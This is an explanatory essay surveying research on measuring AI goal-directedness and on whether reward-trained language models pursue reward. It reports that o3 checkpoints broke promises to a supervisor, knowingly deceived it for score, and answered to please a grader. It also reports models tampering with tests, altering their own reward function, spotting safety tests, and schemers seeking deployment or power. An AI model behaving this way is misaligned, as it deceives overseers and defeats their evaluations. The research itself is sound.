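*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. A device explanation gives a rule that turns inputs directly into outputs, while an agent explanation gives a goal and assumes that the system usually does whatever best achieves it. The observer starts by giving the two kinds equal probability, then uses Bayes' rule to update on how likely the behaviour is under each. A thermostat comes out as a borderline case, as it did for Dennett, but the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, comes out as an agent. Although the network only reacts to the board, "it wants to win" is a far shorter explanation than a list of its weights.

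Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons, and under the possible device rules, each move depended on the previous move and whatever was directly in front of the triangle. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was about 940 times as probable as the device explanation. The agent explanation was also much more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. When the triangle ran in circles, the device explanation was more than a hundred million times as probable as the agent explanation.

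These results depend on which explanations are on the list. If "keep going in circles" had been one of the goals, the circling triangle might have looked like an agent too. When the triangle moved at random, the method gave a 92% probability that it was a device, though both explanations predicted its moves poorly.

In *Discovering Agents* (2023), Zachary Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent, roughly, when it would act differently if its actions had different effects. The frozen bandit policy from "How selection shapes a system without giving it the selection criterion" fails this test because its choices stay the same after the payoffs swap, but the policy together with its learning algorithm passes. Similarly, if birds start hunting by different cues, a moth species may change colour over many generations, though individual moths won't.

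On this definition, a system adapted only by past selection is not an agent by itself, however well it suits the conditions that shaped it. The policy would have chosen right if the right-hand arm had given the reward from the beginning, but only because the training process responds to the effects of actions. The policy is the result of that process.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, built on this work and criticised it. Kenton's method requires someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms", and it can find an agent in a model with the labels but none in essentially the same model without them. It also gives only a yes-or-no answer, whereas MacDermott and colleagues wanted to measure goal-directedness by degree.

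### A score for a mouse

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor. The cheese is equally likely to be at the left or right end, and the mouse can tell which before it moves. The question is how much better we can predict its moves by assuming that it wants the cheese than by tossing a coin.

A goal alone does not yield a prediction, because the mouse may be good or bad at getting what it wants. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every rate of success the mouse could achieve. For each rate they take the policy that is as random as possible while still succeeding that often, so that they assume nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence. (Entropy is the usual measure of randomness, so they call their score *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG.) Then they keep whichever of these policies predicts the mouse best:

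MEG = max over π* of E[ Σ ( ln π*(D) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here D is the mouse's action at a decision, n is the number of options it has, and π*(D) is the probability that the predicting policy gives to that action. The sum runs over all the mouse's decisions, and E averages over its actual behaviour. Subtracting ln(1/n) removes the score that random guessing would get.

For a single decision, the predicting policies all have the form

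π*(a) = e^(βU(a)) / (sum of e^(βU(b)) over all options b)

where U is the utility of an option and β, the rationality parameter, measures competence. At β = 0 the policy is random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more and more reliably.

Suppose that getting the cheese has utility 1, missing it has utility 0, and the mouse goes the right way 90% of the time. With β = 1 we would predict 73%, which is too pessimistic and scores 0.28. With β = 4 we would predict 98%, and the mouse's occasional mistakes then cost so much that the score is 0.27. The best choice is β = ln 9, or about 2.2, which predicts exactly 90%:

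0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + ln 2 ≈ 0.37

MEG is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always finds the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69. Scores add up over decisions, so ten separate runs by the mouse that finds the cheese 90% of the time would give 3.7. MEG is therefore best read as an amount of evidence, and comparing two systems' scores makes little sense if one system made far more decisions.

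Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving β gives the same predictions. Reversing their sign doesn't change it either, since β can be negative. A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese therefore also scores 0.69, because its rate of reaching the cheese is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of giving such cases a negative score, but leave it out for simplicity.

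A lookup table with two rows, "cheese on the left, go left" and "cheese on the right, go right", also scores 0.69, so MEG can't distinguish it from a mouse that imagines the taste of cheese and plans a route. The frozen bandit policy is a more awkward case. It scores about 0.09 for pursuing reward, both before and after someone swaps the payoffs. After the swap, however, the best β is negative, so the policy looks as if it were weakly trying to avoid reward. The policy itself hasn't changed, and it surely hasn't acquired a new goal.

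MacDermott and colleagues also computed MEG in CliffWorld, a windy grid of 40 squares where an agent has to reach a corner without going over a cliff. An agent that did this perfectly had a MEG of 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 16.8 when it was three squares long. More policies do well when the target is large, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing the target.

When the goal is unknown, the method can search a class of utility functions for the one that best fits the behaviour. In CliffWorld this search gave scores between 32 and 35 whatever the size of the target, because the agent always headed for the nearest part of it and so fitted a narrower goal than the official one. The class must not be too broad, because any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. For this reason MacDermott and colleagues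 see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text.

They also prove that the score cannot separate ends from means in one common situation. If a mouse's moves affect the cheese only through their effect on a door, the mouse will appear at least as goal-directed towards the state of the door as towards the cheese.

### Capability and effort

A mouse with a poor sense of smell may want cheese very much and still score badly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove this effect. They define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has towards a given goal, and calculate it as

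(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its capabilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. Random building would reach 15 cm on average, and the model could reach 18 cm if it fully used its abilities. It actually reaches 17 cm, so it scores 2/3, because it gained 2 of the 3 cm it could have gained over random building. A clumsier model that could reach only 16 cm, and does, scores 1.

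The difficulty is finding out what a model could do. Everitt and colleagues used tasks with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high, and tested the parts of each task separately. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, but each measurement of a block is off by about 10%, so measuring several times helps. They first had each model only estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. Then they simulated a builder that makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. They count the gap between this builder's performance and the real model's as a lack of goal-directedness.

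A second task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, given the height of each block. A third was to build those towers as well, while one in five actions went wrong at random and unrelated Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted the task. The last task combined all of this with measuring the blocks.

"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025 on tasks that involved measuring blocks and building towers with them. Most models did not make full use of their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then built a poor tower without taking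 any more. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building specified towers when that was all it had to do, but no better than the others when it also had to plan them.

Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its performance worse. The Gemini models generally did better when the experimenters led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than when they were left to do the whole task, so longer conversations were not the main cause of the shortfall.

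The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and mostly also in a test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. This suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of a model, at least in tasks with blocks, but it is less clear what that property is. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. A low score could then mean that a model is pursuing something else quite effectively. The method measures only directedness towards the goal in the prompt, so it would miss any goal the model already had. The eight models tested are also old now, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

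### Looking for traces in activations

Xu and Rivera define a policy's goal-directedness by comparing two ways of producing it. One is to pick a policy at random. The other is to pick a *reward function* at random and then find a policy that does nearly as well as possible on it. Their score is the probability of getting the policy by the second method divided by the probability of getting it by the first. They also consider sparse reward functions, which reward only a few situations, because a policy has to look further ahead to do well on those.

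Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a large network, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to guess which method produced a policy. If both methods are equally common and the classifier gives the second method a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4. In small random environments with ten states, the best clue was whether the policy chose actions that kept it in the same state. Policies made for a reward function did this less often.

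They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, on mathematics problems. Some versions learned from every token (a word or piece of a word) in each text, and others from a single random token, to resemble a sparse reward. A classifier given only the models' internal activity learned to tell the versions apart. It also worked on models fine-tuned on a different set of problems, and it placed models that had learned from ten tokens between these two groups.

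So the classifier can detect the style of fine-tuning. But its labels were the training methods themselves, and the idea that sparse training makes a language model more goal-directed was an assumption of the experiment. A classifier of this kind can therefore identify how a system was optimised, but not whether that optimisation gave it a goal.

### Systematic and scattered errors

If a system is pursuing the wrong goal, one might expect it to go wrong in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this idea to ask whether AI models fail by consistently doing something unintended or by being a "hot mess". They give a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error in two:

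error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

One test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems in which automatic checks decide whether the model's code works. If the model passes a single check in a share p of its attempts, its error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Its incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is therefore p. Over many checks, incoherence is roughly the chance that a new attempt would pass a check that the model has just failed.

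Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters. On science questions, programming and questions about AI safety, the models were more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. When the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half, the longer half was clearly more incoherent, though about equally accurate. The rise in incoherence therefore isn't due only to harder questions taking longer.

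Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were, if anything, less coherent, though that trend was noisy. Averaging several answers from o4-mini helped a good deal, with variance falling in proportion to the number averaged, up to 32.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which means they improved more at heading for the right point than at reaching it reliably. The researchers conclude that advanced AI's failures on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

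The measurements are useful, but they support this conclusion less well than they seem to, because a system with a stable goal can still make inconsistent errors. The mouse that finds the cheese 90% of the time has an incoherence of 0.9, although, as we have just seen, assuming that it wants cheese predicts its behaviour rather well. An AI that deliberately sabotaged a random 5% of its programming tasks, and did the rest perfectly, would have an incoherence of 0.95, although every failure served a purpose. Conversely, a model that has learned a false date and repeats it every time has an incoherence of 0, although its error is only factual.

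Several critics made related points soon after the paper appeared. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper uses "incoherence" sometimes in this technical sense and sometimes in the ordinary one. According to *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, the measure lumps together problems with different causes and remedies. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the particular models tested.

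Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers and think that badly specified training objectives played no real part in them. They worry that when developers train for the wrong thing, the resulting bias will come to dominate as models get better at everything else. So their results don't count against the kind of failure where a model capably pursues a flawed selection criterion.

### Is any of this objective?

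In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They make several of their arguments by changing the maze in an example about a mouse.

In one version there is no cheese, so every path is equally good for getting it, and a mouse that is looking for cheese cannot be distinguished from one that is wandering about. Rajcic and Søgaard say that this makes the definition too permissive, because any behaviour counts as optimal. But MEG gives every mouse in this maze a score of 0, as they acknowledge in a footnote. That score is correct as a measure of evidence, since nothing the mouse does could affect whether it gets cheese. A score of 0 does not prove that a goal is absent, though, because a hungry mouse may still be searching, like the salmon whose stream has dried up. The obvious remedy is to watch the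 same mouse in a maze with cheese.

In another version, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think that whether this mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how one sets up the model. They are right in this case, because the answer depends on what the observer records. If the goal is to end up in the hole, the mouse doesn't count as goal-directed, because all policies do equally well and the score is 0 on any set-up. But if the observer also records which side the mouse came from, a mouse that always goes left has a score of 0.69 for arriving from the left.

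Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is more serious. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, an end to its hunger, or just something yellow. If all the cheese in its mazes is yellow, "cheese" and "yellow things" get exactly the same score, however long an experimenter watches. The experimenter can separate the two by putting white cheese at one end and a yellow sponge at the other. If the mouse always goes to the sponge, the version of MEG with a minus sign gives 0.69 for yellow things and −0.69 for cheese. However, each such experiment settles only one question, and there are always finer distinctions that nobody has tested.

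The final example puts two mice in the maze, each responding to what the other does. If one heads away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or it may have a bad nose, and the second mouse has to guess which. The simple causal models behind MEG do not allow such loops, and the methods from game theory that do allow them become impossibly slow as the number of choices grows. This limits what researchers can compute, but it gives little reason to think there is nothing to measure, since weather is also hard to compute. Researchers can often get around the problem by treating the second mouse's habits as part of the first one's surroundings, though the first mouse's score then holds only with that particular second mouse.

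Rajcic and Søgaard are equally doubtful about looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given the networks' raw weights did no better than chance at telling which task each had learned. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly. A simpler explanation is that many different sets of weights do the same job, which makes raw weights very hard to interpret. Running each network on a few examples from both tasks would presumably have shown which task it had learned. And in the Sokoban experiments in "Whether goal-directed behaviour needs goal-directed machinery", researchers read an agent's plans from its internal activity and changed its behaviour by altering those plans.

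Rajcic and Søgaard conclude more generally that a measure of goal-directedness describes the fit between a system and the observer's model of it. That seems correct, and MacDermott and colleagues would largely agree, since they describe their own score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. But this doesn't make the result a matter of opinion. Two observers who agree on the mouse's options, the possible outcomes and the maze will calculate the same MEG, just as two observers who measure a car's speed relative to the road will get the same speed. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions and use them in suitable settings.

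Within an agreed frame, the measures can provide evidence against a claim about goals as well as for it. If a mouse scores close to 0 for cheese in many mazes where its moves decide whether it eats, wanting cheese explains hardly any of what it does there. A high score in one maze establishes much less, because a lookup table, a habit or a taste for yellow things could produce it. These alternatives become less plausible each time the score stays high and positive after someone moves the cheese, changes its colour or blocks the usual route.

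The formula for MEG does not include a system's history. Someone who knows that breeders selected a mouse for finding cheese has a good first guess for U, but still has to test it. For a model trained with reward, the obvious first guess is reward, but this is hard to test because doing the task usually earns reward. "What reward-trained models turn out to pursue" describes experiments that separate doing the task from earning reward, including one that varies what a model believes about how it will be scored.

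## What reward-trained models turn out to pursue

CoinRun is a video game where a character runs and jumps through levels to collect a coin. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues studied an agent that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent ran to the end anyway. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a famous case of a model producing the right output for the wrong reason. Another is a program that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took the picture.

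Langosco and colleagues call the CoinRun failure *goal misgeneralisation* because the agent could still play the game but used its skill to get to the wrong place. On the training levels, getting the coin and getting to the end required the same moves and earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour either goal. Hubinger had described this kind of failure in a thought experiment about a maze with a green arrow, and CoinRun showed that it really happens. It is less clear that the agent had either goal. The rule "keep moving right" fits its runs just as well, and a system can follow that rule without representing the end of the level.

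A language model's reward comes from a *grader*, an automated process that scores its work, such as a set of tests or another model. In almost every task, the model could learn either to do what its developers want or to do whatever it predicts the grader will score highly. These two goals lead to different behaviour only where the grader's scores differ from those the developers would give.

### Motivations that training cannot separate

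In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the *behavioural selection model* as a way to compare such candidates. It starts from cognitive patterns, which are any computations inside an AI that affect what it does, from a habit of closing brackets to a plan for getting a high score. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns behind highly scored actions, so a pattern gains influence when it leads to such actions. To predict which patterns will remain after training, we work out what each candidate would make the AI do and how much those actions would help the pattern keep its influence once the AI is in use.

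For a model that learns to write code, the main chain of causes looks like this:

code it writes → checks passed → reward → influence on behaviour after training → later consequences

A *motivation*, in this scheme, is a pattern that favours whatever the AI expects to lead to some result, which can be anywhere along the chain. Suppose training scores the model's code with 100 automatic checks, five of which the developers got wrong. A model that only wants to write the program its user asked for passes 95. A model that wants reward passes all 100, because it gives the five faulty checks the answers they accept. A model that wants to be in use next year, for the sake of some project of its own, does the same. So does a model with no overall aim that likes writing good code and has a habit of giving any odd-looking check the answer it accepts.

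The last three models behave identically in training, so training strengthens them equally. They belong to the three families that the behavioural selection model predicts. *Fitness-seekers* want influence after training, or something that leads directly to it, such as reward. *Schemers* want some later consequence and pursue influence as a means to it. *Kludges* are mixtures of narrow motivations that together happen to produce the best-scoring behaviour. The model that wants what its developers intended loses five marks, so training strengthens it less than the other three.

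The families differ in what they would do elsewhere:

| What the model pursues | In training | If offered high reward for doing obvious harm | In use, with nobody scoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user asked for | Loses marks where the checks are wrong | Refuses | Does what the user asked for |
| Reward | Full marks | Accepts | Unclear, though it may act as if it were still in training |
| Influence after training | Full marks | Refuses, if accepting would get it withdrawn | Does whatever keeps it in use |
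| A distant outcome | Full marks | Refuses, unless accepting helps with the outcome | May seek power that would help with the outcome |
| A mixture of narrow habits | Full marks | Depends on the habits | Depends on the habits |

A motivation can also succeed in training without being on the chain. For example, a model might want a high number in the log where the developers record its rewards. If the model can raise that number only by passing checks, this motivation does as well as wanting reward. If the model finds a way to change the log without changing the reward, it gets the number it wanted, but training does nothing to strengthen the motivation. How well the motivation survives therefore depends on what the model can do.

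Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* develops the first family further. One kind wants reward over the whole *episode*, the set of actions that share a score. Another cares only about the *return* on its present action, which is the reward from that point on, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.5 and a model can have either 3 points now or 5 points at the next step. A model that seeks the most total reward in the episode will wait for the 5. A model that seeks the highest return, meaning discounted reward, will take the 3, because waiting yields a return of only 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Developers of language models usually give a single reward at the end, in which case the two models behave alike and the developers can't tell from training which one they have.

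The period over which a model seeks reward could matter for safety. Redwood Research points out that a model that cares only about one action has little room to do anything ambitious, while one that treats months of deployment as a single episode has a lot. A reward-seeking model may also be a fairly reliable monitor of its own copies, because if it is rewarded for catching misbehaviour, it has no obvious reason to give up that reward for the sake of another copy.

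Ordinary reward-seekers should be the easiest of these to detect. Developers could run an "honest test", in which they give an AI real control of its own reward inside an isolated environment and see whether it sets the reward to the maximum. A pure reward-seeker would do so even if it knew that the developers would never deploy it afterwards. However, it may not believe the developers. And if they keep discarding models that fail, they may end up with one that wants to stay in use and passes the test for that reason.

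### What decides between them

If several motivations do equally well in training, something else has to explain which one a model develops. A schemer must work out that a high score serves its own goals, and must be able to notice when it doesn't. Training never exercises the second ability, so Redwood Research suggests that the model might lose it and end up simply wanting the score. Pressure for speed favours narrow habits, because a model can carry them out without reasoning about reward. But habits don't help with unfamiliar tasks, and a model that meets enough of them will score better if it can work out what each grader rewards.

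Training also doesn't always produce one of the best-scoring motivations. Many models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever having tried certain ways of exploiting their graders, so training can't strengthen them. The model that writes good code and loses five marks may therefore survive, especially if earlier training made its motivation prominent. Early accidents can matter too. A model that tries an exploit clumsily and gets a low score may never try the subtler version that would have scored well.

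Readers of the proposal objected that it leaves out reflection. An AI that thinks about what it wants, over long periods and in exchange with other AIs, might change its motivations in ways that reward never selected, as people have done through culture. Mallen accepts this and thinks reflection may even be the main cause of AI motivations. Another objection concerns the argument that schemers are likely because a model could want many distant outcomes but could want reward in only a few ways. We learn little from counting the possibilities unless we know which of them a neural network learns most easily. The behavioural selection model allows for such biases but provides no way to calculate them.

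This makes it good for generating hypotheses but poor for choosing among them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), co-written by Shlegeris, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to provide a common basis for comparing the competing arguments, which have mostly been qualitative.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

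In CoinRun, researchers could separate the two goals by moving the coin. To separate doing the task from pleasing the grader, they need to change the model's beliefs about what the grader wants. Telling the model what the grader wants doesn't reliably change those beliefs. When researchers told GPT-5.5 that the grader and the user wanted different things, it treated this as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. Another model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so in its case siding with users would also be reward-seeking.

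*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) describes an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI that avoids this problem. The researchers train a model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, all written as if some claim were true. The model then tends to treat the claim as fact. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI acting on that information, because the model might otherwise just copy the behaviour.

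The first claims were about matters of taste in programming, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. But one false belief is not enough to show that a model is trying to please the grader. If the documents say that the grader likes double quotation marks and the model starts using them, it may have inferred that users like them too. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and so adopted the style.

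The researchers therefore make two copies of the model and give them opposite beliefs. One copy learns that the grader wants a feature f and that another authority, such as the user, wants the reverse. The other copy learns the opposite. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference in how often f appears:

gap = rate of f (grader wants f, user doesn't) − rate of f (user wants f, grader doesn't)

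The gap is about zero for a model that ignores both parties, positive for one that follows the grader, and negative for one that follows the user. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues convert the rates to log-odds, because a model that already uses double quotation marks 98% of the time can increase that rate by at most two percentage points.

To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. In one comparison, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over the user by 81 percentage points. The version trained to please users did less well, leaning slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training,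 since the original model already favoured the grader, but the check was still not a complete success.

### A training run seen from inside

The main results come from four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of its reinforcement learning for capabilities. None had received safety training. The researchers made 36 altered copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three matters of style, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and tested the copies on 14 sets of programming tasks.

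The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Gaps within pairs without the grader changed much less. The growth was clear on short programming problems and on a task involving a promise to a supervisor. It was smaller and less certain on exercises from a programming benchmark and on tasks that combine code with a moral dilemma, and the researchers do not know why.

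Højmark and colleagues separately examined whether later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, along with several other explanations such as longer reasoning, and found that none accounts for the growth. The flat results for the other pairs do not rule out better absorption, because a model that cares equally about users and leadership would show no gap between them however well it had learned what each wanted.

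The next experiment tested honesty instead of style. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain tool, and then finds that it cannot finish the job without it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the job while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
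|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The change of belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one. A second task, which pressures the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

The 87% does not show that the documents made the model dishonest, because the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had seen any of them. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. In that version of the story, OpenAI's leadership wanted the job finished at any cost, so the model kept its promise against the supposed wishes of its developers. Reward-seeking can therefore look like good behaviour. A model of this sort will be honest wherever it thinks honesty scores well, so its honesty in tests is a poor guide to how it will behave when it thinks nobody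 is checking.

The team also obtained two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks scored only by automatic tests. Both had learned to tamper with the tests instead of solving the problems. On one choice of style, whether to build a list in one line or with a loop, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points in the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original model. In the model based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15, and Redwood had already noticed that this model learned to exploit its rewards less readily. The invented documents did not mention tampering with tests, so a narrow habit of tampering would not explain why the models also became more responsive to a grader's preference about lists.

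### How far the experiment goes

All the evidence about growth over training comes from one training run of one model, and the tasks were mostly short. The researchers had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked, so a gap of zero in a new model could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the documents failed. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. The released version of o3 had further training that these checkpoints lacked.

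The method measures whether a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. It doesn't show that reward is the model's final goal. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. Their test resembles the one in *Discovering Agents*, except that they change only what the model believes about the effects of its actions. The frozen bandit policy would fail this test too, whereas the late o3 checkpoint passes.

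The contrast also does not rule out a more innocent reading, in which the model could be treating the grader's preferences as part of the task. Someone sitting an exam who hears that the examiner wants answers in blue ink will probably use blue ink, even if the head teacher prefers black, because following the examiner's rules is part of sitting the exam. This seems a natural explanation for quotation marks, but it is much less convincing for the broken promises. In some of those cases, the model acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was deceiving the supervisor and went ahead because of how it expected to be scored.

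In another example, which needed no invented documents, the user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data revealed a grader that rewarded even ones. A late checkpoint reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. Højmark and colleagues chose this example because it is striking, so it does not show how often this happens. Across their own tests for reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Because the second figure is higher, reading a model's reasoning would miss some of these actions.

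### More talk of graders

OpenAI researchers studied the same training run in March 2026 by reading the model's written reasoning. They looked for *metagaming*, their term for reasoning about scoring or oversight that is not part of the situation described in the task. Metagaming became more common during training, in both safety and ability tests. The share of samples in which the model explicitly identified a safety test as one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no safety tasks.

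In the task with regulatory reports, metagaming increased steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase there. Incentives also mattered. In another task, when the model learned that scoring above some threshold would stop the developers from deploying it, its remarks about being evaluated increased a good deal over training. They did not increase when scoring below the threshold had that consequence.

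A model may work out how someone will score it and then not act on that knowledge. One test checked whether the model would misreport its own survey answers to a safety board. Over training, the model came to speculate about a much wider range of possible rewards, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the beginning. OpenAI also found that the model very rarely succeeded in exploiting rewards throughout this part of the run.

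The effect of later safety training varied by task. In the task about regulatory reports, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. The large drop in metagaming could mean that the model acquired better reasons for behaving well or that it stopped writing the old ones down.

Findings from Anthropic suggest that this second possibility is real. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the task nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, the internal activity differed between training environments that were easy to exploit and those that were not, and the difference grew during training. When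 researchers suppressed the representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell. This is better evidence than a remark about graders because it shows that the model used the representation to get its score.

### Exploiting a task and valuing reward

In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* (2025), Turner argues that these results are consistent with his 2022 claim that trained systems do not aim at reward. He says people use "reward hacking" for two things. In *specification gaming*, an AI finds an unintended solution that scores well, such as writing the expected answers into a program instead of computing them. In *reward optimisation*, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the recorded reward. Turner says his 2022 essay was only about reward optimisation, and he thinks nearly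 everything researchers have observed is specification gaming.

The clearest test of the second kind that Turner cites is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 study by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a version of Claude on tasks it could exploit in increasingly serious ways, then gave it a chance to alter its own reward function. Turner says it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Even several times that many would be rare. But a model may rarely take an action because it seldom thinks of it, and the formula in "How selection shapes a system without giving it the selection criterion" shows how slowly training strengthens such a thought even when acting on it would earn more reward. The low count therefore measures how often that model tampered, but is weaker evidence about whether more training on tasks it could exploit would have made tampering common.

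Turner also warns against taking at face value a model's statement that it wants a high reward. The statement may be a loose way of saying "do well", an imitation of how people write about AI, or a step towards some other aim. He therefore wants better tests of what a model mainly cares about. The experiment with invented documents, published the following year, is one such test, because it relies on what happens when the belief changes and not on what the model says about itself.

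He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, because language models have read many stories in which clever AIs pursue reward, and may come to behave like the characters. He also thinks it would be easy to produce such a system on purpose, perhaps just by telling a model to put reward first. But he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce one spontaneously. To prove him wrong, a trained system that can either get a higher reward signal or complete the task, but not both, would have to choose the reward more than 70% of the time, in varied situations. It must do this without having been told to maximise reward or shown examples of doing so. It must also try to influence the signal itself, for instance by deceiving whatever assigns the reward or by changing stored values. He makes a second prediction with the added condition that the behaviour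 must come from reinforcement learning itself, and not from stories about AI in the training text.

The o3 results do not meet these conditions. The model that answered 4 chose reward over the task, but it did not try to change how the grader worked. However, the conditions are stricter than Turner's own definition of a reward optimiser, which does not require a model to try to influence the reward signal. A model could meet that definition just by producing whatever graders score highly.

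One reader of the essay suggested that o3 wants to "solve the task" in a sense closer to the reward than to what people intended, since tampering with tests counts as solving it. Another asked why the distinction should matter once a model is in use, when there is usually no reward signal to overwrite. A third answered that it changes which precautions are worth taking, because protecting the reward mechanism is much more important if the model would attack it. In one borderline case, an AI asked to reduce a program's running time altered the timer so that it always read zero. Whether that counts as tampering with the reward or gaming the task depends on whether one regards the timer as part of the scoring rule or as an instrument that supplies the rule with data.

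A model that aims for a good verdict from its grader has a goal that nobody intended, whether or not it would also take control of the reward signal. Turner's distinction matters to the question of goals mainly because saying that a model maximises its reward signal is a stronger claim, which the evidence so far does not support.

### Reflexes and flexible pursuit

People who use these models every day have a different reason to doubt that the models pursue reward. Højmark and colleagues report that METR, which evaluates AI models, detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Yet many programmers rely on the model, which would be nearly useless if it treated every request as a test to exploit. One such user argued in 2026 that most of the annoying behaviour in ordinary use comes from reflexes left by training,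 which differ from the flexible pursuit of reward.

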